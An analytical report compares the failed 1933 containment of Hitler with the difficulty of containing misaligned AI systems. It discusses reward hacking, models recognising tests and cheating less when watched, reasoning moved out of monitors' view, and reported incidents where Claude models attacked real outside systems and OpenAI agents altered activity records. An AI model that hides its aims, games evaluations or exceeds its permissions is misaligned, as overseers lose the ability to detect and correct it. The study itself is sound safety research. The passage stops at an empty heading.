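# Features that could make AI systems harder to contain than human extremist leaders

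## What containment means and how to compare a leader with an AI system

Containment means keeping a powerful actor useful while preventing it from taking power its backers did not mean to give it, and staying able to remove it. Politicians have tried to contain extremist leaders, and companies and governments may try to contain AI systems that they rely on but do not fully trust. In this report, extremist leaders are politicians hostile to the existing order whom established elites bring into office expecting to control them. Restrainers are the people and institutions that try to contain a leader or an AI system. The best-known attempt to contain a leader began in Germany in January 1933, and most of its safeguards were gone within two months.

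### The German bargain of 1933

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The Nazi Party was the largest in the Reichstag, the German parliament, but it had no majority. It had won 37 per cent of the vote in July 1932 and 33 per cent that November, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Hitler Comes to Power*. Hindenburg had already "definitely refused" when Hitler asked in November 1932 to lead a cabinet independent of the Reichstag, according to *Hitler Sworn in as German Chancellor*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report from the day of the swearing-in.

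Two months later, former chancellor Franz von Papen and other conservatives persuaded Hindenburg to change course, as History Today's *Adolf Hitler becomes German Chancellor* recounts. They wanted to use the Nazi Party's popularity for their own purposes and thought they could control Hitler.

They had some reason to think so. Only two other Nazis, Wilhelm Frick and Hermann Göring, joined Hitler in the cabinet. Conservatives held the other eight posts, and the cabinet decided by majority vote. Papen became vice-chancellor and commissioner for Prussia, by far the largest German state, and secured the right to attend every meeting between Hitler and the president. Hindenburg had to sign any emergency decree and could dismiss the chancellor. Papen boasted that within two months they would have pushed Hitler "so far into the corner that he'll squeak", as quoted in German History in Documents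 and Images, an online collection of historical sources.

But the deal also made Göring acting interior minister of Prussia, which put the largest police force in Germany under a Nazi. Papen was nominally his superior, but Göring often acted without consulting him. In the first week of February, Hitler brought the cabinet a decree that let the police hold people without charge. Papen's government had drafted it the previous November, and Hindenburg signed it. After a fire destroyed the Reichstag building on 27 February, a second decree suspended basic civil liberties, and the conservative ministers did not oppose it.

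On 23 March, 52 days after the appointment, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which allowed the cabinet to make laws, even unconstitutional ones, without the consent of parliament or the president. The Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act* describes a vote of 444 to 94, with armed Nazi paramilitaries around the building. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, the government had kept all 81 Communist deputies and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats from taking their seats. The courts could have objected but did not, since most judges regarded the procedure as legitimate.

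The Enabling Act left two legal restraints on Hitler. Its text, in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, left the president's powers "unaffected", and the act was to lapse if another cabinet replaced the existing one. President Hindenburg could therefore still legally have ended the act by dismissing Hitler, but he never did. When Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, Hitler took over as head of state.

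A leader who holds office can still be removed, as happened in Italy ten years later. Benito Mussolini had governed for more than twenty years, since King Victor Emmanuel III appointed him prime minister in October 1922. In July 1943, after Allied troops landed in Sicily, his senior colleagues on the Grand Council of Fascism voted against him. *The Italians surrender* gives the count as nineteen to seven, while other accounts give nineteen to eight. The vote had no legal force, but later on 25 July the king told Mussolini that Pietro Badoglio, a soldier, would replace him, and military police arrested Mussolini as he left the meeting.

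### Terms for the AI side of the comparison

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training produces the model weights, the stored numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run or copy the model. Each running copy is an instance, and thousands can run at once from the same weights. An instance becomes an agent when it takes actions over many steps, such as running programs or sending messages, to complete a task.

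"AI system" is a looser term than "leader". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses it for a model's weights and design together with surrounding parts, such as the databases the model searches and certain prompts. This matters for containment because, while removing Hitler had one meaning, removing an AI system could mean stopping an instance, withdrawing a model from use, or deleting every copy of the weights.

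Access is to an AI system what office is to a politician. Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's affordances, the resources and opportunities through which it can affect the world, from its permissions, the authorisations to use them. They advise giving a system only the permissions it needs for its task. In 1933, German conservatives carefully limited the number of Nazis in the cabinet but let a Nazi control the Prussian police. By this standard, giving up the police was a larger mistake than conceding the cabinet seats.

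A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from pure malfunction, where a system does harm by breaking down. Either could lead to a loss of control, and they expect occasional malfunctions even if researchers solved misalignment. Only the misaligned system resembles Hitler, so comparing AI with a leader leaves out the danger from malfunctions.

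It also makes the large assumption that an AI system will have aims of its own that conflict with those of its users. Researchers disagree about whether such systems will exist and be capable enough for it to matter. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023), who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, explained how such aims might arise. Developers often train a system by measuring the results of its actions and rewarding good measurements. The system can then get as much reward by corrupting the measurement as by doing the work. If developers catch and penalise small cheats, the system may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat only where nobody will find out. Christiano thought it unclear which of these the system would learn. He called the talk's conclusions "somewhat speculative" and put their probability at "tens of percent" rather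 than very likely.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, presents two recommendations from earlier work. One is to make catastrophe from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a significant research priority. The other is to put resources first into the risks of narrower and more peripheral software, because superintelligence is hypothetical. Stix and colleagues give no figure for the risk, but they think it highly unlikely that society would never face a threat of losing control. Their judgement covers malfunctions as well as misalignment, so it does not settle how likely misaligned systems are. Any conclusion from comparing a leader with an AI system therefore depends on a misaligned system existing. A reader who thinks such systems improbable can accept that one would be very hard to contain and still not worry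 much.

### The four steps of containment

People trying to contain an actor have to notice the danger, decide to act, carry out the decision in time, and keep the actor from returning. In the German and Italian cases, containment succeeded or failed at different steps.

Papen knew more about Hitler's plans in 1933 than he acted on, so detection was not the main problem. On 29 January, the day before Hitler was appointed chancellor, Papen learned that Hitler meant to dissolve the Reichstag, win a majority, and then pass an enabling act. When people around Papen voiced alarm, he told them that he had Hindenburg's confidence. An AI system with hidden aims could defeat its restrainers earlier than Hitler did, by keeping them from detecting those aims.

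The conservatives repeatedly failed to decide to act. They did not contest the decree issued after the Reichstag fire or the Enabling Act. In June 1934 Papen finally spoke against the terror of the Nazi stormtroopers, at the University of Marburg. The propaganda ministry suppressed the text, and Papen threatened to resign and tell Hindenburg why. He stayed after Hitler said he agreed with the criticism, promised to lift the ban, and proposed that the two of them see the president together. Skill in persuasion affects this step. Skill in planning does too, because a good planner can make acting always look premature or too damaging.

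Two weeks later it was too late to carry anything out. SS men ransacked Papen's office and shot three of his associates, and guards held him in his villa with his telephone line cut. The Italian king, by contrast, still had police who would arrest Mussolini on his orders. For an AI system, the features that matter at this step are its number of copies, its speed, and a lack of rivals who would help bring it down.

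The last step is to prevent a comeback, and the Italians failed at it. German paratroopers freed Mussolini in September 1943, and he headed a German-backed state in northern Italy until April 1945. In January 1944 a court of that state sentenced to death five of the six council members it had caught. Germany had also failed to prevent a comeback before 1933. Hitler's attempted coup of November 1923 led to his arrest and a temporary ban on his party, and as late as 1928 the party won less than 3 per cent of the vote. Yet he became chancellor less than ten years after the coup attempt. Ageing and death eventually rule out a comeback for any human leader, but they also remove the people who restrain him, as happened when Hindenburg died.

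| Step | Feature of the AI system | What the matching human limit gives the restrainers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | Hidden aims | A leader who needs followers has to tell them roughly what he wants |
| Decide to act | Persuasion | One person can work on only a few restrainers at a time |
| Decide to act | Planning | A leader misjudges opponents and overlooks openings |
| Carry the decision out in time | Many copies | A leader has one body, which police can arrest |
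| Carry the decision out in time | No rivals | Ambitious colleagues may gain from a leader's fall |
| Carry the decision out in time | Speed | A leader's moves take days or weeks, and others can respond |
| Keep the actor from returning | No ageing or death | Time removes every leader in the end |

This report assigns each feature to the step where its effect is probably greatest. This is a simplification, because some features affect more than one step. For example, persuasion can also keep people from noticing a problem, and copies make an AI system easier to bring back as well as harder to remove.

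All four steps have to succeed, so a weakness at any one of them greatly reduces the chance of containment. Suppose, for illustration, that restrainers have an 80 per cent chance of completing each step once they have completed the steps before it. Their chance of completing all four is then about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). If hidden aims halve the chance of noticing, they also halve the chance of completing all four. This calculation understates the chance of success when restrainers get more than one try, as they often do. Hindenburg, for example, had eighteen months in which he could have dismissed Hitler.

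### A test for each feature

It is tempting to list everything an AI system can do that a person cannot and to treat the length of the list as the answer. Many differences between people and machines do nothing for or against containment. Four questions help to sort them:

1. What did the human limit do for the restrainers?
2. Does the AI system lack that limit?
3. Is the difference a present fact, a trend, or an assumption?
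4. What offsets it?

Mussolini had only one body, so a handful of police at one door could take him into custody for the Italian king. An AI model can already run in many places at once, but it is a separate assumption that its instances would work together for a common aim against their users. An AI model is easier to contain in one respect, because every instance, unlike Mussolini, needs a computer that somebody owns and can switch off.

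The third question matters most for a fair comparison. Arguments about AI risk often move from what systems do now, to what they will do if progress continues, to what a superintelligence could do in principle, and these claims deserve different weight. For example, Stix and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep rising along established trends, and economic and strategic pressure to put AI systems into higher-stakes uses. Both forecasts are reasonable, but neither is about what a system would want.

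Offsets can be specific to a feature, like the computers in the example, or general. The two main general offsets are that an AI system has no popular following and no legal standing. A popular following means people who will vote, march, fight or disobey orders for it. Legal standing means recognition in law as a person who can hold office, own property, make contracts and claim rights.

It is also hard to decide when containment has failed. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control over AI. Some definitions cover only cases where people have no clear path to regaining control, while others include cases where recovery is possible. Stix and colleagues' scheme grades events by severity and persistence, from deviations that are fairly easy to contain, through losses that people can reverse only at great cost, to permanent losses such as human extinction. Political failures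 of containment also vary in degree. Mussolini's return to power lasted about nineteen months, while Hitler's rule lasted twelve years and ended only with Germany's defeat in a world war.

### Earlier comparisons and their limits

Writers on AI have made such comparisons before, most broadly in a January 2026 catalogue that matches each of thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with historical or natural precedents, from Cortés in Mexico to parasitic fungi. Its closest parallels to the German bargain are cases of hired force. The Praetorian Guard, which Augustus created to protect Roman emperors, later murdered emperors and once auctioned the throne. The Ottoman Janissaries are a closer parallel to AI because the state tried to train them to be loyal. It took boys from Christian families, raised them in barracks, and made them the sultan's personal slaves. This worked for generations,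 but the corps later mutinied, killed a reforming sultan, and blocked changes to the army until Mahmud II destroyed it in 1826.

The catalogue also includes a recent failure at the fourth step. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the removal last. More than nine in ten employees threatened to resign, and Altman was back within five days.

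A collection like this is useful for finding ways that control can fail. The Janissaries, for example, show that careful training does not guarantee loyalty. But the collection is weak evidence of how often armed servants turn on their masters. It was compiled to show that fears about AI have precedents, so it gathers cases that went badly and leaves out palace guards who served loyally.

Chin illustrates "sudden loss of control" with a single case, the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973. The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, ended 46 years of democratic rule, and governed for 17 years. Chin argues from this case that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful actor with different objectives, and that the loss is hard to prevent and hard to reverse. The paper acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but suggests that a sufficiently autonomous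 AI agent might one day orchestrate something similar through remote coordination.

The argument depends more on that suggestion than on the coup. Chile's officers already had soldiers, tanks and aircraft, whereas an AI agent would first have to obtain such things or persuade people to use them on its behalf. Chin concedes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically leave out the concrete physical steps. The Chilean case is more direct evidence that a popular following helps a leader less than one might suppose once the army has decided to act. Allende's coalition raised its share of the vote from 36 per cent in 1970 to 44 per cent six months before the coup, but the army still overthrew him.

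Christiano compared the risk from AI systems with how revolts work in general. An AI system has reason to obey if it expects the others to stay obedient and help stop it, but loses that reason if it expects them to rebel. Coups work the same way, and a shock such as a war could trigger either kind of revolt. Christiano thought the more likely danger was not one AI system scheming against a human world, but a world in which AI systems run most important activities and monitor one another, and few people understand what is going on. The analogy with an extremist leader fits that world poorly, because there is no one to arrest and those doing the restraining may themselves be AI systems.

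A single historical case can prove that an outcome is possible, but it cannot establish how likely the outcome is or which circumstance was decisive. In Germany in 1933, experienced politicians lost to Hitler in 52 days despite having a cabinet majority, a sympathetic president and advance notice of his plans. The case also suggests what to look for elsewhere, such as a seemingly minor grant of power over the police. Italy in 1943 differed in that it was losing a war, its king was willing to act, and Mussolini's own colleagues had turned against him. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

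Analogies also bring along features that nobody meant to include. Papen and his friends wanted Hitler for his voters, and those voters also made him hard to drop, because Hindenburg's circle saw military dictatorship as the only alternative to including the Nazis. People will want an AI system for the work it does. If they find it hard to drop, that will probably be because the work has come to depend on it.

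## Reading the aims of a leader and of an AI system

Hitler published his aims years before the conservatives gave him office. In *Mein Kampf* (two volumes, 1925 and 1926), he attacked parliamentary government, blamed the Jews for Germany's troubles, and called for the conquest of land in the east. In September 1930 he told a court in Leipzig that his party would gain power by constitutional means and then shape the state as it thought right, which is roughly what he did in 1933. Containment failed even though these aims were public, so it is unclear how much an AI system would gain by hiding its own.

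### What open aims were worth in 1933

Papen and his allies knew roughly what Hitler wanted, but they mistook his more extreme aims for campaign talk and expected their hold on the cabinet and the president to contain the rest. A fuller account of his aims would probably not have changed their minds, since their main error was overestimating their own strength.

Hidden aims do the most damage where restrainers would have acted on a warning. In the earlier illustration, with an 80 per cent chance at each step, halving the chance of noticing the danger lowers the restrainers' overall chance of success by about 20 percentage points. If they are so reluctant that their chance of deciding to act is only 10 per cent, their overall chance starts at about 5 per cent, and halving the chance of noticing lowers it by less than 3 points. The conservatives of 1933 were close to this level of reluctance.

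Still, the example of 1933 probably makes leaders' openness about their aims look less useful than it usually is. Hindenburg turned Hitler down in November 1932 partly because of what Hitler stood for. The president's office wrote to Hitler that a cabinet under his leadership would turn into a party dictatorship. People also tend to remember the extremists who gained power, so the comparison leaves out politicians who announced similar aims and never came near office because of them.

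A leader has little choice but to reveal some of his aims, because voters, party workers and street fighters will not follow him without some idea of where he is going. He can hide part of his programme. In November 1938 Hitler told German journalists in private that circumstances had forced him to talk almost only of peace for years. But he could not have hidden all of his programme and still built a mass party. An AI system gets its access by being useful, so it needs neither supporters nor a programme to attract them. Lacking a popular following weakens it in other ways, but it also means that people trying to contain it lose a warning that politics normally provides.

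### Why an AI system's aims are hard to read

Training produces whatever aims an AI model has, and nobody writes them in. These aims exist only as patterns across the model's weights, so a developer cannot find them by looking up a line in a file.

Asking an AI model about its aims is a poor way to learn them, because training shapes its answers about itself along with everything else. A model rewarded for describing itself as honest and helpful will do so whatever else it has learned. A politician can lie about his aims too, but his statements originate with him, and his old speeches, letters and friends can contradict them.

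A model may behave well in a test because it has good aims or because it has recognised the test. Suppose that testers put the chance that a model is misaligned at 10 per cent, and that a well-aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2 per cent. If a misaligned model usually recognises the test and passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9 per cent. Repeating the test adds little evidence if the model recognises it every time.

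Testers who cannot read a model's aims could be dealing with any of three situations, and they call for different responses:

- **Concealed aims.** The model pursues something its developers would not accept and acts so that they do not find out. This is the situation most like that of a politician with a secret programme.
- **Aims unknown even to the developer.** Training has produced an aim that nobody has identified. The model hides nothing, and it may behave well for months until it meets circumstances that nobody tested.
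- **No stable aims.** What the model pursues depends on the task, the wording of its instructions and what it takes its surroundings to be. It can do serious damage, but it would not hold to a purpose for ten years, as Hitler did between his failed coup and the chancellorship.

The comparison with an extremist leader fits concealed aims well, unknown aims fairly well, and unstable aims badly.

### Models that recognise tests

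In May 2026 Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight*, a study of how well people can oversee AI systems and how that might change. They drew on a literature review, their own analysis and 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, campaigning organisations and universities. They concluded that oversight depends on features of current models that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. One such feature is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out in ordinary language as they work. People and other AI systems can read it for signs of trouble, but later models may not write it.

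*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI's summary of the study, reports that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. The researchers listed more than twenty ways those techniques could degrade. The experts disagreed about several important matters, including whether developers will adopt designs that reason entirely in internal states and how much one can learn from honeypots, staged situations meant to tempt a model into misbehaving. In May, much of this was still a forecast based on interviews, which deserves less weight than a measurement.

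By December, AISI had measured the same features in tests of leading models before release (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). Many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the US company Anthropic, in 96 per cent of runs the model considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Considering that there may be a test is different from concluding that there is one, and a model that had the same suspicion just as often in ordinary use could not rely on it to decide when to behave well. But testers can no longer assume that a model believes a staged situation is real.

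There is less evidence on whether suspecting a test changes what models do. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models during automated audits and scored how far a sense of being tested shaped their choices. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked that sense to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report how the choices changed, an omission that cheema (2026) criticised in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might treat the exercise as unreal and become less careful, and the two responses would have opposite implications for safety.

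*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, using a honeypot in which the model could take a forbidden shortcut. When a line was added to the instructions saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. Across a whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for the next best model, Opus 5.5. Yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grading system, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as often as Opus 5.5.

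This work took a few days, and peralice called it very tentative. If it holds up, tests built from recognisable traps will make such a model look more honest than it is. This could happen without a hidden plan. A model could learn from training that certain kinds of situation call for good behaviour, much as drivers slow down near speed cameras without having any secret purpose. But a restrainer who has only the test results cannot tell whether the model has a hidden plan or has just learned this habit.

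### Whether outsiders can check the aims

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that the models covered had severe misalignment that was unknown to the company and present across all kinds of situation. It based this judgement on four arguments, which drew on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how the company had trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour. From each argument, Anthropic concluded only that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

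Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would not all fail for the same reason. Evaluation awareness could weaken at least two of these arguments together, because the record of earlier models and the assessment of current ones both depend heavily on how models behaved while Anthropic was observing them. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed.

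The safety argument also depends heavily on the model's aims being good. Anthropic thought its other safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had unknown and pervasive misalignment. The German conservatives, by contrast, knew that Hitler's aims were bad and relied on the restraints around him.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the overall risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had warned that some misaligned reasoning could go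 unnoticed in the company's tests.

The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. They judged how well a written argument held up, and did not find a hidden aim or show that one was likely. Their result is still important for containment because a company with full access to its own models made its best written case that the models' aims were safe, and informed outsiders did not think the case was conclusive.

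### Four break-ins during tests

The closest look at what AI models were pursuing when they did harm comes from accidents during cybersecurity tests, in which four Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outside organisations. Each model's task was to retrieve a secret piece of data from a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

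In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding any other case as serious. The company first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment in September, admitting that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

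The investigators got better evidence by rerunning the models from chosen points in the transcripts with different information and checking whether their actions changed. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. When the investigators made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh instances that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when the investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

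The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when the investigators added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model persuaded itself that it was using a replica of the entire internet, then realised its mistake and stopped. It continued the attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

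Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, favouring whatever let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything. It also found no instances working together, as OpenAI's agents had in a separate attack in July 2026. This behaviour fits unknown or unstable aims much better than it fits a politician's secret programme, because the company had not known how strongly its models would hold to a task, and small changes in circumstances altered what some of them did.

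This is only partly reassuring. Anthropic was assessing its own products, although it also signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an independent investigation. The models hid nothing in these four incidents, but that is too few to show that models never do, and there is evidence from elsewhere that some do. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter records of their own activity, although their written reasoning openly showed what they were doing. The safety checks before release also gave Anthropic no warning of misalignment this severe.

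An honest mistake by a model can also defeat oversight. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught the Mythos 5 incident after it happened. The monitor would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. Other safeguards, which block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

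In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, and always after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The surroundings were in fact simulated, so it is hard to know what those two models would do in a real case.

The same uncertainty applies to another incident, from AISI's own testing. Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, some of which affected real people, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Improved training may have given the newer models better aims, or the models may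 have recognised that they were being evaluated.

### What restrainers can do to a model and not to a politician

People trying to restrain an AI system can test it in ways that were impossible with Hitler. They can rerun a situation with one detail changed and compare what the model does, as Anthropic's investigators did many times. They can put it through thousands of situations, including ones that would be illegal or impossible to stage for a person, and question it at any point. They can also read its working notes and examine the internal activity that produced them. Papen had to judge Hitler from promises, rumours and his own impression of him. These methods make a model's unknown aims much easier to discover than a politician's, though they help less if the model recognises that the situations are staged.

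Written reasoning is the most useful of these sources at present, but it is becoming less complete. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes. A model with more of this ability can do more of its reasoning where a monitor cannot read it. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI instructed them to, though they struggled to do so over very long stretches. AISI had no figures on how often this happens without an instruction. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers commonly use one AI agent to check another's actions and reasoning, so less complete reasoning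 weakens that check as well.

The obvious alternative is interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. For years, the field's most ambitious aim was to explain that mechanism completely. Google DeepMind's team turned away from that aim in 2025, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Another was the growing need to investigate incidents, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

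Researchers have tools that can identify some of what a model is representing. One of them, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in a model's activity at one stage affect what comes later, then averages these measurements over a large amount of text to produce a fixed translation from internal activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar patterns of activity, making a separate translation for each group, and largely discarding the groups that gave poor readings. Their version was better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they asked readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a laboratory meeting.

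In other research, Anthropic has found internal thoughts that do not appear in a model's output, and has trained Claude to translate such thoughts into readable text. By December, the company was regularly using monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey did not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. In the break-in assessment, they gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's writing was more confident than its internal state.

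Finding a concept in a model is also not enough to identify the model's aims. A reading may show that a model is representing the idea of a test, but it takes further work to establish whether that idea affects its choices, and more still to establish what the model would do with greater access and nobody watching. In December 2026, interpretability could sometimes help establish whether an idea affected a model's choices, but it could not certify that the model had no dangerous aims.

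If written reasoning fades before these tools mature, restrainers will lose both a way to notice danger and a way to convince decision-makers that they need to act. Taylor (2026), in a summary of *Loss of Oversight*, counted written reasoning among the most compelling evidence for convincing them. A minister or a company director can read a paragraph in which a model plans to cheat and understand it at once. Opponents of Hitler had similarly readable evidence in his book, which they could quote to raise the alarm. Internal readings need an expert to interpret them, and experts may disagree, which gives anyone who would rather wait a respectable reason to do so.

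## How persuasive AI systems are compared with political leaders

People who have found evidence against an AI system still have to convince whoever can restrict or withdraw it, and the system may be arguing against them. Persuasion here can mean moving a mass audience, such as an electorate, or winning over gatekeepers, the few people whose consent an actor needs to gain or keep power.

Hitler's appointment as chancellor depended on both voters and gatekeepers, but the gatekeepers decided it. His support among voters made him useful to the conservatives, but Hindenburg agreed to appoint him only after Papen and his allies, whom Hindenburg trusted far more than Hitler, argued for it. An AI system already at work in a company or a government would also mostly need to persuade gatekeepers. However, the best measurements of persuasion, for both Hitler and AI, are of effects on the general public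 rather than on gatekeepers.

### What Hitler's speeches did for the Nazi vote

German authorities in the 1920s thought Hitler's speeches were dangerous enough to ban. Bavaria banned him from speaking for two years in March 1925, and many other states followed. After the bans ended, he campaigned far harder than any rival, and within a few years his fringe party was the largest in Germany. It is natural to conclude that his speeches caused the party's rise.

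In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) tested whether Hitler's public appearances increased the Nazi vote. They traced 455 appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. The party chose where to send Hitler and favoured populous areas, so simply comparing visited and unvisited places would be misleading. Selb and Munzert instead estimated how likely each county was to get a visit, paired visited counties with unvisited ones of similar likelihood, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in each pair from one election to the next. They did not use places just outside the visited areas for comparison, because the appearances might also have affected votes there.

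Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of the eligible electorate, in either direction, and almost none could be distinguished from zero. The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler chartered an aeroplane and made 21 appearances. Hitler gained more than two million votes between the two rounds. His speeches seem to have won him some of those votes, but far too few to change the result.

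This method detects only local effects. If newspaper coverage of a speech in Hamburg had moved voters all over Germany, the Nazi vote would have risen equally in visited and unvisited counties. Selb and Munzert thought this unlikely to matter much, since the Nazis' own national paper had a small circulation and the public media were mostly hostile. They also left open whether the speeches helped in other ways, such as by raising money.

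In a second test, radio helped whoever controlled it. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena et al., 2015) estimated how well each area could receive broadcasts and compared reception with the Nazi vote. As Selb and Munzert summarise the findings, exposure to radio went with lower Nazi support before 1933, when most political content was pro-government, and with higher support soon after the Nazis took power and gained control of the mass media.

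Selb and Munzert point to mass unemployment, weak institutions, and a lack of support for democracy among both elites and the public as explanations for the Nazi vote. These studies do not support the popular explanation that Hitler was an irresistible orator. An AI system would therefore not need extraordinary eloquence to match the electoral effect of his speeches. Based on the radio results, control of the channel may matter more than skill in using it.

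### What AI systems do in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

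The average effect was 9.4 points, or 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who had disagreed. A month after one set of conversations, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by using facts. Those told to argue from facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be as persuasive as they could. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of only about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

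Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas in the larger study conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

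Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o scored 62 per cent when instructed to argue from facts and 78 per cent otherwise. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell but its persuasiveness did not rise. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Accuracy may fall because a speaker who has to produce many claims quickly runs short of accurate ones.

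Rand also worked on a *Nature* study of AI models that argued for candidates in real elections in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American part had 2,306 participants. A model that favoured a participant's own candidate slightly strengthened that preference, and a model that favoured the opponent had a larger effect. The participants knew the model would try to persuade them, so knowing this does not fully protect people from persuasion.

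### Trials against paid and expert persuaders

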